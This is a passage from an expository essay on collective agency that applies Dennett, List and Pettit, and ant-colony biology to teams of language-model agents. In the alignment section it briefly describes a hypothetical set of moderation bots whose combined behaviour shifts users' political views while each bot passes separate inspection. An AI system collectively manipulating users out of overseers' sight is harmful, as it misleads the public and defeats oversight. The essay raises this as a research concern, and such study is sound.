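# Superagents and collective intelligence, and what interacting language models can show about them

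## What is a superagent?

A superagent is a group of agents that people can usefully describe as a single agent with its own beliefs and goals. Ant colonies, companies and states are the usual candidates. Philosophers and biologists have long argued about when this description fits. AI researchers have taken up the question more recently, because developers now run language models in teams.

A good first case is a firm staffed entirely by language models. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a small consultancy of this kind, built by the researchers. A client sends in a request. For instance, a regional bank wants a larger market presence and better profit margins. A research director oversees the work, a cost analysis specialist studies one part of it, a web search intern looks things up, and a communication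 director writes the proposal for the client. Each is a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text) with a prompt that gives it a role. At every turn, they email the others on their contact lists.

One can describe the consultancy as a number of models exchanging emails, with each reply depending on the messages before it. Someone with the full log and enough patience could trace how a figure that the intern found ended up in the proposal. One can also describe the consultancy the way a business newspaper describes any company. Suppose that the firm wants to impress the bank and believes that the bank's rivals have neglected small towns, so its strategy is to recommend opening branches there. If the bank now halves its budget, anyone who accepts this description will expect a cheaper plan for the same towns, without needing to read any of the emails.

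Both descriptions cover the same events. We can judge the talk of strategy by checking whether the expectations it gives us come true, but not from the organisation chart alone.

Here, an *agent* is a system whose behaviour observers can usefully predict by ascribing beliefs and goals to it. A *language-model agent* is a large language model with a role, and often with memory and tools, so that it can act and exchange messages over many steps. A system can meet one definition without meeting the other. Engineers tend to use "agent" for any model with a role in its prompt, as Shen and colleagues do. That usage describes how the system was built and leaves open how far beliefs and goals predict its behaviour.

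A *group* is any set of interacting agents, and its *members* are the agents in it. A group may or may not be an agent itself. *Collective intelligence* is a group's ability to solve problems better than its members could working apart. If a group is a superagent, its members are its *subagents*. The consultancy is a group. It may have collective intelligence, and it may be a superagent, in which case the intern is one of its subagents.

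### The three stances

The definition of an agent comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he considered someone who plays chess against a computer and wants to predict its next move. He distinguished three prediction strategies, which he called stances.

From the *physical stance*, the player predicts the computer's move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature, tracing the input energies through the circuits. This would work in principle but takes far too much calculation, so in practice people keep it for breakdowns, such as predicting that an unplugged computer will not reply. From the *design stance*, the player ignores the hardware and follows the program, assuming that every part does its job. From the *intentional stance*, the player ignores the program too, credits the computer with goals (checkmate, winning pieces, defence) and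 information about the board, assumes that it is rational, and works out which move would be best. Dennett thought in 1971 that this was already a human opponent's best hope, because the strongest chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

Intentional predictions are more convenient than design-stance predictions, but they can fail in more ways. Both fail if the machine malfunctions, and an intentional prediction also fails if the design is poor, for example because the program has a blind spot that no rational player would have. An intentional prediction depends on beliefs as much as goals, and Dennett included misinformation among the things a predictor has to take into account. If the consultancy's intern brings back interest rates from ten years ago, we should expect a proposal that would make sense at those rates.

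Dennett thought that doubts about whether the chess computer *really* has beliefs were misplaced. His definition requires only that somebody can explain and predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, so a thing counts as an intentional system relative to the strategy of whoever is predicting it. One person can take the intentional stance when playing against the computer, the design stance when rewriting its program and the physical stance when repairing it, without contradiction. Dennett considered the choice pragmatic, and remarked that a player is free to refuse the intentional stance and lose to the computer.

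The intentional stance can apply to groups as well as to single bodies or machines. As a working criterion, a group is a superagent when ascribing beliefs and goals to the whole improves prediction. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) use nearly the same test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, ascribing collective agency to a group when treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The alignment researcher Jan Kulveit, who wants a mathematical theory of agents composed of other agents, puts more weight on brevity. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, he reserves the word "agent" for systems that can be described briefly and efficiently in the intentional stance. For example, "The cat is chasing the mouse" takes six words, while a physical description of the cat would be enormous.

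*Hierarchical Agency*, a dialogue between Kulveit and the language model Claude, contrasts ant colonies and corporations with random crowds. Claude proposed the contrast and Kulveit accepted it. An ant colony may be easier to predict by treating it as one thing that tries to survive, grow and protect its queen than by tracking the encounters of individual ants. The same is often true of a corporation. A random crowd is probably easier to predict from individual behaviour and the physics of crowds.

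The word "improves" in the criterion implies a comparison with some alternative. For the chess computer, the alternatives were descriptions of its circuits and code. For a group, an observer can also take the intentional stance towards each *member* and work out how the members will affect one another, and this is usually the strongest alternative. An economist who predicts a price from the plans of buyers and sellers does this without supposing that the market wants anything. The firm-level account of the consultancy therefore has to improve on an account in which the director wants one thing, the cost specialist wants another, and their correspondence produces the proposal.

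The description of the firm as a single agent could be better because it is more accurate or only because it is much shorter, and the criterion leaves open which of these should count. Someone who could rerun every model on every email could stop referring to the firm's "strategy" without losing accuracy, though their description would be longer. Brevity may seem too weak a reason to say that a firm believes something, and some philosophers have given stronger arguments that groups have attitudes of their own.

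If observers may choose goals freely, everything passes the test and counts as an agent, so any serious use of the test has to rule this out. A stone, for example, could be described as indifferent between all possible outcomes, which would make whatever it does as rational as anything else it might have done. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a description like this makes no false predictions, but no informative ones either. Goals that someone invents after the event ("the firm must have wanted to lose the contract") have the same defect. A useful ascription has to commit the observer in advance to what the group will do when circumstances change, such as when the bank's budget is halved, and it has to be possible for the group to do something else.

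Agency in this sense comes in degrees. A gardening club with a committee and an annual show is slightly more predictable as a unit than its members' other interests would suggest, and a central bank is much more so.

### Performance, integration and agency

People who call a group intelligent, or an agent, may be making any of three claims. The *performance* claim is that the group does better at some task than its members would working apart. The *integration* claim is that the members affect one another enough that nobody could predict the group's behaviour by studying each member in isolation. The *agency* claim is that the group has goals, in the sense that we can predict what it does by ascribing goals to the whole.

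Collective capabilities and collective goals are easy to confuse. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy AI agents, defines emergent collective agency as the appearance of "new collective capabilities or goals that no single agent possesses". Because of the "or", this definition includes a group that has become good at something but has no goals. The survey *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) separates the two with the example of termites. A colony can build a mound and a single termite cannot, which is a difference in capability. It would also be odd to model one termite as having the goal of building a mound, yet that goal may be highly predictive of the colony's behaviour, which is a matter of agency. The survey treats goals as independent of ability, so a colony that was bad at building could have the same goal.

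The claims also require different evidence. Establishing performance requires a score for the group and a fair comparison with its members working alone. Establishing integration requires testing whether a member behaves differently when the others do. The best evidence for goals is whether the group finds another way to the same end when someone blocks its usual route. A few ordinary cases show how much the answers can differ from one claim to another.

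If 101 jurors each have a 60 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and they decide independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the general result in 1785. The jury does far better than any single juror, but we don't need a group-level goal to explain this, because we can predict the jury's performance from the jurors' accuracy and the way the votes are counted. The jury is also hardly integrated, and the result depends on this, because jurors who copy one another contribute fewer independent judgements.

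A voting body may still be an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated countries whose citizens vote on how much to pollute. They found that treating each country as a single agent predicted the outcomes well under two voting rules, but failed under a rule that lets one randomly chosen citizen decide.

A panicking crowd is different. When an alarm goes off in a theatre, people run because their neighbours are running, and they jam the main door while a side exit stands open. The members are tightly coupled, since where each one goes depends on where the others are going. But they perform terribly, and would have got out faster by ignoring one another and walking. We can predict the jam by ascribing the goal of getting out to each frightened person, but not by ascribing it to the crowd, because an agent with that goal whose members could see both exits would use both.

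Ascribing a goal to a group can help predict what the group will do, even if it pursues that goal badly. Suppose a government wants to recover a lost province. It picks generals for their loyalty, its war and finance ministries hide their plans from each other, and every campaign ends in defeat. Its citizens might have done better without it. A neighbouring state would still be foolish to ignore the government's goal, because knowing it makes the next budget, round of conscription and attack easier to predict.

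The ministries in that example are poorly integrated and the goal survives, but there is probably a limit to how poorly integrated a superagent can be. Suppose a thousand copies of one language model were all instructed to sell insurance and had almost no contact with each other. "They want to sell insurance" would be true of the group only because it was true of each copy, and the group-level description would add nothing except brevity. So a superagent seems to need enough integration for the whole to do things we wouldn't expect from the members' separate goals. The theatre crowd shows that even a lot of integration is not sufficient.

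For the consultancy, this means that an excellent proposal is evidence of performance and frequent emails are evidence of contact, but neither is much reason to think that the firm wants anything.

### Why alignment researchers care

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Most of it concerns one model acting for one principal, the person or organisation it works for. Shen and colleagues observe that safety research mostly considers the behaviour of individual models, even though developers increasingly deploy models in groups. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, which Kulveit leads in Prague, made a related complaint when it announced its work. It uses the term "alignment interface" for the boundary between any two systems with different goals, such as a developer and its model or a company and its government. Researchers often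 study one interface and ignore the rest of the world, which is safe only if the problems at different interfaces are mostly unrelated.

Some of the dangers that worry these researchers depend only on how well a combined system performs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of separate narrow systems that plan research, predict the properties of molecules and synthesise chemicals. Someone who connected them could use them to design dangerous compounds well beyond the ability of any one system. The combination needs no goal of its own, since a malicious user can supply one.

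Group-level goals would be a different kind of problem. The same survey imagines moderation bots on a large social network. Each bot only filters unwelcome posts or raises engagement, but together they steadily shift users' political views. Even if researchers could predict the bots' behaviour by treating the group as aiming to shift those views, an inspector who checked each bot separately might find nothing wrong.

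In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect the question to become more pressing as models improve. They suggest that fully automated corporations could become group agents, with representations and motivations distinct from those of their members. Groups of AI systems would also have advantages that human organisations lack, since the members could all be copies of one model and could communicate so quickly that an AI chief executive might almost literally talk to every employee. In the interview with Filan, Kulveit raises a more gradual possibility, in which existing firms and states move more and more of their thinking from people to AI and carry on as the same agents, while the people inside them lose the bargaining power they had because they were needed.

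The essay *a phylogeny of agents* argues that an AI firm could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. It points out that observers could view the same firm as a market of ideas and goods, as a system that predicts its surroundings, or as a black box that maximises some quantity.

All this was largely speculative when *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* appeared in February 2025. The paper reported no known example of collective agency among advanced AI agents. Its closest example was a swarm of simple robots, modelled on termites, that built large structures without central coordination. By August 2026, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cited several experiments on groups of language models. It reports that in one of them, agents prompted to consider what the others might do organised themselves into "integrated, goal-directed units". The claims that these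 units were integrated and that they were goal-directed need separate evidence.

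## Where do groups fit among intelligent systems?

People usually try to understand a team of language models by comparing it with something more familiar, such as an ant colony, a firm or a brain. The choice affects whether they expect simple, interchangeable members, as in an ant colony, or members with careers and rivalries, as in a firm. Some researchers have tried to make such comparisons less haphazard by placing very different systems on one map.

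### Maps of possible minds

In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces this idea to the philosopher Aaron Sloman's "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds" (1984). Sloman wanted to study how possible designs for minds differ, instead of looking for one definition that separates minds from everything else. He later paired the space of designs with a space of "niches", or sets of requirements that a design might have to meet. A design that suits one niche may do badly in another, so comparing two designs usually produces a list of trade-offs rather than a yes or no.

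Biologists make similar maps of bodies, called *morphospaces*, which describe a wide variety of forms with a few numbers. For instance, three numbers capture most of the variety in the shapes of shells, as Harré, Drysdale and Ruiz-Serra (2025) explain in *An AI Theory of Mind Can Enhance Our Collective Intelligence*. Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Cognition spaces*, do the same for cognition, which they treat as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They point out that biologists have never agreed on a definition of life either, but have still learned a lot by plotting living things along a few dimensions and seeing where they cluster.

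Solé and colleagues drew three maps with three axes each. The first covers living systems without neurons, such as bacteria, slime moulds and small living robots built from animal cells. Its axes are spatial, computational and developmental complexity. The second covers animals with nervous systems, their societies, and artificial agents. Its axes are agency, computational complexity and the complexity of the interactions between agents. Ant colonies rank high on the interaction axis, although each ant is fairly simple. The third covers pairs of a person and an AI system. Its axes are the complexity of the AI, the person's control over the interaction, and the depth of the exchange between them.

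On the second map, Solé and colleagues use "agency" to mean a system's capacity to regulate its dealings with its surroundings to keep itself going, which differs from Dennett's sense. They write V for the system's distance from breakdown (starvation, say, or irreparable damage) and J(π) for the total V it can expect over some period if it follows π, its rule for choosing actions. Agency is |∂J/∂π|, or how much J changes when the rule changes. A hungry bird scores high because a slightly worse way of foraging could kill it. Dennett's chess computer scores close to zero however well it plays, since losing does it no harm.

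The consultancy of language models that Shen and colleagues built would also score close to zero on the agency axis. If its owner began deleting consultancies that lost clients, its score would rise at once, with no change to any model or prompt. So the large gap that Solé and colleagues report between living things and artificial systems on this axis means that little is at stake for the artificial ones. A group of models could score low on this axis and still have goals that help to predict its behaviour.

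All three maps have large empty regions. Solé and colleagues suggest that evolution may never have reached these regions, that physics may forbid them, or that engineers may not have tried to fill them. They think that much of the empty space on the map of systems without neurons consists of designs that nobody has built yet. On the third map, the region for complex AI systems that hold rich conversations with people was mostly empty until large language models appeared. Before then, nobody could have told from the gap alone whether such systems were impossible or just had not been built yet.

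Solé and colleagues place systems on these maps relative to one another and state that the space has no metric, so one system can be further along an axis than another but not twice as far. This makes it hard to know what a "large" gap is, because stretching an axis would widen any gap along it. They also acknowledge that some of the dimensions affect one another. The choice of axes is unsettled too, since the caption to the third map replaces the person's control with the person's cognitive complexity. A brilliant user who can no longer manage without a chatbot would score low on control and high on cognitive complexity.

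None of the maps has an obvious place for a group made up only of language models. The nearest entries on the second map are robot swarms and groups of programs that learn together by trial and error. The third map includes loosely coupled multi-agent systems, but as partners for people.

### Solid and liquid brains

An older distinction from Solé's work, between solid and liquid brains, is easier to apply. The parts of a *solid brain*, such as neurons, stay in place and have lasting connections, while the parts of a *liquid brain*, such as ants or immune cells, move around and interact briefly. An ant that finds food can leave a scent trail for others to follow, and the connection between those ants fades with the trail when the food runs out. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises a talk in which the computer scientist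 Melanie Moses described such trails as maps that a colony makes of its world.

Harré and colleagues treat solid and liquid brains as two ends of a spectrum. They place human groups towards the liquid end because people meet, part and meet again. But groups also have solid features, since friendships can last for decades and each member has a solid brain. The parts of a solid brain can also be complex. Harré and colleagues cite a finding that an artificial neural network needs between five and eight layers to imitate a single neuron from the cortex. It is still unclear which problems suit liquid brains better than solid ones.

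Groups of language models can be either. The consultancy is fairly solid while its contact lists, which determine who can email whom, stay the same. But its operator could rewrite every list between messages, which no surgeon could do with the connections in a brain.

The flexibility of liquid brains may have drawbacks. Solé and Seoane (2022) observe in *Evolution of Brains and Computers* that ants have small brains and get much of their cognitive power from interacting. At the workshop where Moses spoke, Solé noted that ant species with larger colonies tend to have workers that are more specialised and individually less intelligent. Millhouse and colleagues add that it is unclear how far this extends to other collectives.

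There is good evidence from ants that larger colonies favour specialisation. In *Larger colony sizes favoured the evolution of more worker castes in ants*, Bell-Roberts, Turner and colleagues (2024) compared 794 species, whose colonies ranged from 7 workers to almost 15 million. About three quarters of the species had only one physical type of worker, or caste, and the rest had up to four. Species with larger colonies had more castes, but specialised workers might have made the larger colonies possible, so Bell-Roberts and colleagues reconstructed the order in which the traits evolved. Extra castes appeared only in lineages that already had large colonies, and the ancestors of the species with several castes had colonies more than 3.5 times as large as those of the other species.

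Workers in large societies also seem to take fewer resources to build. Matte, Guénard and colleagues (2025), in *The evolution of cheaper workers facilitated larger societies and accelerated diversification*, found that ants reached large colony sizes by putting less material into each worker's exoskeleton, not by shrinking the workers. But castes and exoskeletons don't measure intelligence, so the evidence that workers in large colonies are less intelligent is weaker than the evidence that they are specialised.

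A developer who expands a team from five language models to five hundred can use the same model for all of them, so the members need not get simpler. A tight budget might push the developer towards smaller models, which would be a bit like the ants' trade-off. Specialisation is also less permanent than in ants, because a new prompt can turn the consultancy's cost specialist into its intern, while an ant's caste is fixed during its development.

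### What makes a colony a superorganism

Ant colonies are the standard example of a *superorganism*, a colony so integrated that biologists regard it as a single organism. Some writers have used the word for human society and even for the whole Earth, but evolutionary biologists usually require much more than cooperation before they use it.

The biologist Jacobus Boomsma has proposed especially strict requirements for superorganisms, which Bourke (2023) sets out in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*. A single pair must found the colony and stay committed to each other for life. No new genes may enter the colony after its founding. And the workers' bodies must become irreversibly specialized for helping during development, leaving them unable to mate. Boomsma calls groups whose members can still mate with outsiders "societies", however elaborately they cooperate, and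 argues that superorganisms never evolve from them.

The argument for lifelong monogamy uses Hamilton's rule, which predicts that natural selection will favour raising siblings over having offspring when *b* × *r*(sib) > *c* × *r*(off). Here *b* is the number of extra siblings an animal raises, *c* is the number of offspring it gives up, and the *r* terms are its relatedness to each. Relatedness to offspring is 0.5. *Quantifying the configurational complexity of biological systems in multivariate 'complexity space'* notes that ants have an unusual genetic system in which full sisters are related by 0.75. A sister is related to her brother by only 0.25, so her average relatedness to siblings is also 0.5. The *r* terms then cancel out, and selection favours helping whenever *b* is greater than *c*. If the mother took a new mate, later siblings would be less closely related to a worker, and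 the worker might do better by leaving.

Bourke accepts much of this but thinks it underrates conflict. Even in a monogamous family, a daughter may gain by replacing her mother as queen, and colonies had to contain such conflicts before they could become fully integrated. Bourke describes a gradual process in which a group forms, stabilises and is then transformed. *Molecular patterns and processes in evolving sociality* describes the members as unable to live alone by the end of this process.

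Ant species differ in whether their workers can reproduce. *Larger colony sizes favour greater division of labour between queens and workers* (Turner, Bell-Roberts and colleagues, 2026) classified 546 species and found that workers are completely sterile in only 42 per cent. In another 47 per cent, workers can produce sons but not daughters, which Boomsma's requirements allow. In the remaining 11 per cent, they can produce both. Turner and colleagues estimate that complete sterility evolved about 17 times and disappeared about 20 times, and that workers regained the ability to reproduce sexually about five times. A lineage can apparently reverse the commitment over generations, although an individual worker cannot.

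Very little of this applies to language models, because the requirements concern reproduction. Bourke expects no evolutionary conflict between genetically identical cells, because they share an interest in passing on the same genes. Copies of one language model have no such shared interest, even though they may look like ideal clones. If someone tells one copy to act for the buyer of a house and another for the seller, they will haggle. A firm could never be a superorganism in Boomsma's sense either, because its employees have families elsewhere, but it can still have predictable goals.

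### Several descriptions of one colony

The essay on a phylogeny of agents, mentioned in the previous section, describes three hypothetical experts watching harvester ants forage. The economist sees a market, in which a strong scent trail works like a high price and draws workers towards good food. The biologist sees a superorganism trying to survive. The cognitive scientist sees a system that stores memories in its trails and divides its attention by sending workers to different places. All three treat the colony as some kind of agent, and each description developed because it helped people in that field predict something they cared about.

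The essay proposes to trace how these ideas of an agent developed and which of them share ancestors, much as biologists trace the descent of species. Its authors hope this family tree would show which ideas researchers can safely combine. So far there is no finished tree, and no one has tested whether one would help.

Its main example is a fully automated firm. An economist might find that the firm obeys the law, responds to prices and earns money for its shareholders. A decision theorist might find that it pursues its stated objective perfectly. Someone who studies cooperation might find that it is helping drive a dangerous race between companies, and a biologist might worry that it is as fragile as a field planted with a single crop. The essay uses these verdicts to argue that one firm can be both aligned and misaligned.

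This is a useful warning for anyone who plans to inspect an AI firm in only one way. But the descriptions in the example don't contradict one another. The experts are applying different standards, and a firm can be law-abiding, profitable, fragile and bad for the world at once. It would be more troubling if two experts ascribed different goals to the same firm and predicted different behaviour, for example after a change in the law. Then at least one of them would be wrong, and observers could find out which by watching what the firm did.

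### Language-model groups beside ants, firms and brains

The table compares a group of language-model agents with the three systems people most often liken it to. Entries in italics are the author's own comparisons, based on general knowledge, and the other entries come from sources.

| | Language-model group | Ant colony | Firm | Brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Members' ability** | *High and broad* | Low, with much of the colony's ability coming from interaction | *High and broad* | Low beside the whole, though each neuron is complex |
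| **Similarity of members** | *Often copies of one model with different prompts* | Close relatives | *Mostly unrelated people with different training* | Genetically identical cells |
| **Channel of communication** | Written messages | Scent trails and brief contacts | *Speech and writing* | Lasting connections |
| **Memory** | *Message logs, shared files and the models' weights* | Partly in scent trails | *Files, routines and people's heads* | *Changes in the connections* |
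| **Copying and replacing members** | Easy, since operators can copy, pause and reset them | *No copying, but the queen keeps producing workers* | *No copying, and hiring is slow* | *Very hard* |
| **Can members leave?** | *Usually only if the operator removes them* | Not in a superorganism, whose workers cannot live alone | *Yes, by resigning* | *No* |

The entry on written messages describes the consultancy of Shen and colleagues. The entry on copying comes from Solé and colleagues, who apply it to artificial systems in general. The entries for ants come from Solé and Seoane (ability), *Quantifying the configurational complexity* (relatedness), Harré and colleagues (communication), Moses's talk (memory) and *Molecular patterns and processes* (leaving). The brain's entries on ability and communication also come from Harré and colleagues, and its entry on identical cells comes from Bourke.

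The members of a language-model group are individually capable, which makes the group much more like a firm than like an ant colony or a brain. An ant colony obviously forages better than one ant, whereas a single language model could often do the consultancy's whole job, so a claim that the group performs better needs to be tested against one model working alone. The members are also very similar to each other, and in this respect the group is closer to a body. A firm whose employees all had the same education, memories and blind spots would be very unusual, and would probably make the same mistake in every department.

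The last two rows have no good parallel in nature. Employees who dislike a decision can resign, and that threat gives them some influence over what the firm does. A language-model agent usually can't make that threat, and its operator can replace it with a fresh copy in seconds. Because agents are so easy to copy, researchers can also run experiments that would be impossible with people.

### A separate class or part of a continuum?

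Some researchers doubt that a sharp line separates collectives from other intelligent systems. McMillen and Levin (2024), in *Collective intelligence*, place cognitive capacities on a spectrum. They use the psychologist William James's definition of intelligence, the degree of ability to reach the same goal by different means, and apply it to groups of cells as well as to animals and swarms. On this view even a human being is a collective, because a brain is a very large number of cells that signal to one another. Moses's talk was titled "All Intelligence Is Collective, but Not All Collectives Are Intelligent".

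Experiments with mixed groups lend this view some support. Solé and colleagues describe work by José Halloy and co-workers, who put small robots among living insects. The robots imitated the insects' chemical cues and movements. The mixed groups reached collective decisions in the same way as insect-only groups, and a minority of robots could sway the outcome. Solé and colleagues conclude that collective intelligence comes from the interactions and not from the nature of the members. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the robots were designed to interact just as insects do. The result is weaker evidence about members that can discuss the group and form plans for it.

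Boomsma takes the opposing view that natural selection produces adaptations for the good of the whole only in organisms and superorganisms, which arise in a single step when entire cohorts of helpers lose their independence. In this account, societies belong to a separate domain and do not turn into superorganisms by becoming more complex. Solé and colleagues also report a more general worry that defining cognition broadly enough to cover anything that organises itself or responds to its surroundings would make the word trivial.

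The two sides are partly answering different questions. McMillen and Levin ask which systems researchers can usefully study with the tools of behavioural science, and systems can suit those tools to different degrees. Boomsma asks where a new kind of organism comes from, which can be an event. Bourke combines the two views by arguing that the transition to a new kind of organism happens generation by generation but looks like a step over the long run of evolution. Sloman expected something similar of the space of designs, which could have many breaks of different kinds rather than being smooth or split in two.

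The continuum is the better starting point for superagents because agency in Dennett's sense comes in degrees. Real groups might still cluster, with most barely agents and a few strongly so. Nobody has yet plotted enough groups of language models to know.

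## Can a group hold beliefs and goals that its members do not?

When people say that a company wants something, they may only mean that the people in charge want it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) considers reading "Microsoft intends to increase its profits" this way, as a claim only about what its managers, board members or shareholders intend. If this reading were right for every group, no group could hold a belief that its members lacked. List and the philosopher Philip Pettit think that some groups do hold such beliefs, and their argument starts from a problem with counting votes.

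### Three reviewers and a software patch

Suppose three reviewers, A, B and C, have to decide whether to release a software patch. They agree to release it if and only if it works and is safe. A thinks it works and is safe. B thinks it works but opens a security hole. C thinks it is safe but doesn't fix the bug.

| | It works | It is safe | Ship it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
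| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

None of the reviewers has made a logical mistake. But if the team adopts the majority view in every column, it holds that the patch works, that it is safe, and that it should not ship, which breaks the team's own rule.

The team could avoid this by voting only on the conclusion, in which case B and C outvote A and the team holds the patch back. Or it could vote only on the two premises and derive the conclusion from the results, in which case it ships the patch even though most of its members would have held it back. The team's decision therefore depends on which procedure it uses, even when no member's opinion changes.

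The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager found this problem in courts. Suppose three judges must decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant broke it. The defendant can win or lose depending on whether the court counts the judges' votes on those two questions or their votes on the outcome. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, called the general problem the *discursive dilemma*, since it can affect any group that makes decisions based on reasons. In one example, the employees who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They will do it if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees doubts a different one of these premises, so a majority of two to one accepts each premise. A vote on the premises would commit the company to a sacrifice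 that all three employees reject.

A group can also get into this position gradually. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September, it has to decide whether to cut other spending. Different majorities could support the first two policies and reject the third, which would make the party's policies inconsistent unless it is willing to borrow.

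### The impossibility theorem

List and Pettit proved that there is no better voting rule if the rule has to meet a few conditions that seem natural given majority voting.

They consider two or more people who answer yes or no to a set of connected propositions. Combining degrees of confidence is a different mathematical problem. The set contains at least two simple propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. In the patch example, P is "it works", Q is "it is safe", and "P and Q" is "ship it".

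Each person's judgments are rational in a specific sense. They are *complete*, meaning that the person accepts either each proposition or its negation, and *consistent*, meaning that the person never accepts both. They are also *deductively closed*: if some of the propositions that a person accepts entail another one in the set, the person accepts that one too. A voting rule takes everyone's judgments and produces a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit ask for a rule with these properties:

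- *Universal domain*: the rule works for every possible combination of rational individual judgments.
- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the members swap their sets of judgments with one another, so nobody's opinion has special weight.
- *Systematicity*: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.
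- *Rational group output*: the group's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

No rule has all four, and the patch example proves this for three people. Anonymity and systematicity together imply that only the number of votes matters, so propositions with equally many votes must get the same verdict. "It works", "it is safe" and "do not ship it" have two votes each, so the group must accept all three or reject all three. If it accepts them, it is committed both to shipping and to not shipping. If it rejects them, completeness forces it to accept "ship it", which entails "it works", which it has rejected.

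For larger odd-sized groups, List and Pettit add people in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both. This keeps the three vote counts equal. For even-sized groups, they construct a tie between "P and Q" and its negation.

The proof applies equally to voting rules other than majority rule, including those that require two thirds of the votes or unanimity, and even one under which the minority wins.

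### How groups get round it

Real groups hold fairly consistent positions, so they must give up at least one of the conditions. List and Pettit describe several ways to do this.

A group can avoid the problem if its members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all the yes voters are on one side and all the no voters are on the other. If the number of members is odd, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. The patch reviewers can't form such a line. Only C denies that the patch works, only B denies that it is safe, and only A wants to ship it, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, where there is room for only two. Discussion might bring their views closer together, although List and Pettit are cautious about whether it generally does.

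The team could also give up anonymity and let a lead reviewer decide, either always or only when the votes conflict. List and Pettit think company directors often have this power implicitly.

Voting on the premises gives up systematicity, because the team then treats the conclusion differently from the other propositions. Treating it differently seems sensible for the patch, but it requires the members to agree on which propositions are the premises. A reviewer who feels sure that the patch should not ship may treat that conviction as a reason to doubt that the patch is safe.

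Finally, a group can give up completeness by endorsing only what a very large majority accepts. With *k* propositions to vote on, a threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* guarantees consistency. The patch involves three propositions, so each needs more than two thirds of the votes, which in a team of three means all of them. The reviewers aren't unanimous about anything, so the team would have no opinion, even about whether to ship. List and Pettit also mention accepting contradictions, or refusing to draw conclusions from what the group has accepted, but they doubt that a group could act on the results.

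### Reading a group's beliefs off its members

*Group agency and supervenience* (List and Pettit, 2006) uses these results to examine what group beliefs are. One set of facts *supervenes* on another if the first cannot change unless the second does. List and Pettit accept that a group's judgments supervene on its members' contributions, so no group mind exists independently of the members. But they argue that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot, in general, depend only on the members' judgments on that proposition, and has to depend on their judgments on many propositions at once.

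Suppose that the patch team votes on each premise, and that C comes to agree with B that the patch works but is unsafe. A is still in favour of shipping, and B and C are still against it. But "it is safe" now has only one vote, so the team's decision changes from shipping the patch to holding it back. Someone who knew only what each reviewer thought about shipping could not tell which decision the team had made.

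The qualification "in general" matters because if one member dictates everything, the group's view of each proposition is that member's view. A team of language models whose lead agent makes every decision could be perfectly consistent and still hold only the lead agent's beliefs.

The dilemma can also arise without interaction. The reviewers could vote in separate rooms, without communicating, and the counting rule alone could still give the team a verdict that most of them reject. So a gap between what a group decides and what its members think is not evidence of integration. Interaction may also shift a group's choices, but it does so through the members' influence on one another.

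### What makes a group an agent

A group whose judgments are perfectly consistent is still not an agent unless it acts on them, and the theorem restricts only which judgments a rule can produce. Suppose someone asks three engineers at different companies, who have never met, for their opinions on a patch, counts their votes on the premises, and derives a verdict. Two of the engineers may disagree with the verdict, so it doesn't just summarize their views on shipping. But nobody will act on it, and it would be strange to say that the three engineers had become a new agent that believes in the patch.

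In *Group agency*, List and Pettit (2011) argue that group agents really exist over and above the individuals who compose them. On their functionalist account, a system counts as an agent because of what its internal states do, not what it is made of. According to List, an agent needs representational states, which encode how things are, motivational states, which encode how it would like things to be, and the capacity to act on the two together. For example, List goes to the kitchen because he believes there is tea there and wants to drink some.

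Older theories often based group agency on shared intentions and joint commitments. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that List and Pettit's conditions can hold even if the members share no beliefs or desires.

The patch team could meet these conditions. It might keep a record that the patch is safe, have a standing aim of fixing bugs without endangering users, and employ someone who releases or withdraws patches based on that record and aim. Suppose a customer then reports that the patch leaks passwords. If the team corrects its record and withdraws the patch, the record has been working as a belief, but not if the patch stays up regardless of what is in the record.

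List thinks that successfully predicting a group's behaviour by treating it as an agent is good evidence that it has beliefs and goals, but he denies that being predictable in this way is what makes it an agent. Dennett thinks it is enough. Researchers would study much the same behaviour on either view, though List's gives them an extra reason to look for the beliefs and goals themselves. These might be easier to find in a team of language models, whose operator can keep every message and file, than in a cabinet meeting.

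List bases his case that group agents are real on their role in explanation. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as rational agents, and theorists of international relations did the same for the United States and the Soviet Union during the Cold War. If we can't make sense of an entity's behaviour without ascribing agency to it, List argues, we have a provisional justification for thinking it is an agent, just as we have for believing in gravity. A better theory could remove that justification.

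This excludes many groups, including pedestrians on a street, workers on strike and villagers who cooperate on a public good, because the individuals remain the agents even when they act together. A party whose members are evenly divided can still be an agent, as long as explaining its overall behaviour requires treating it as one.

### The individualist objection

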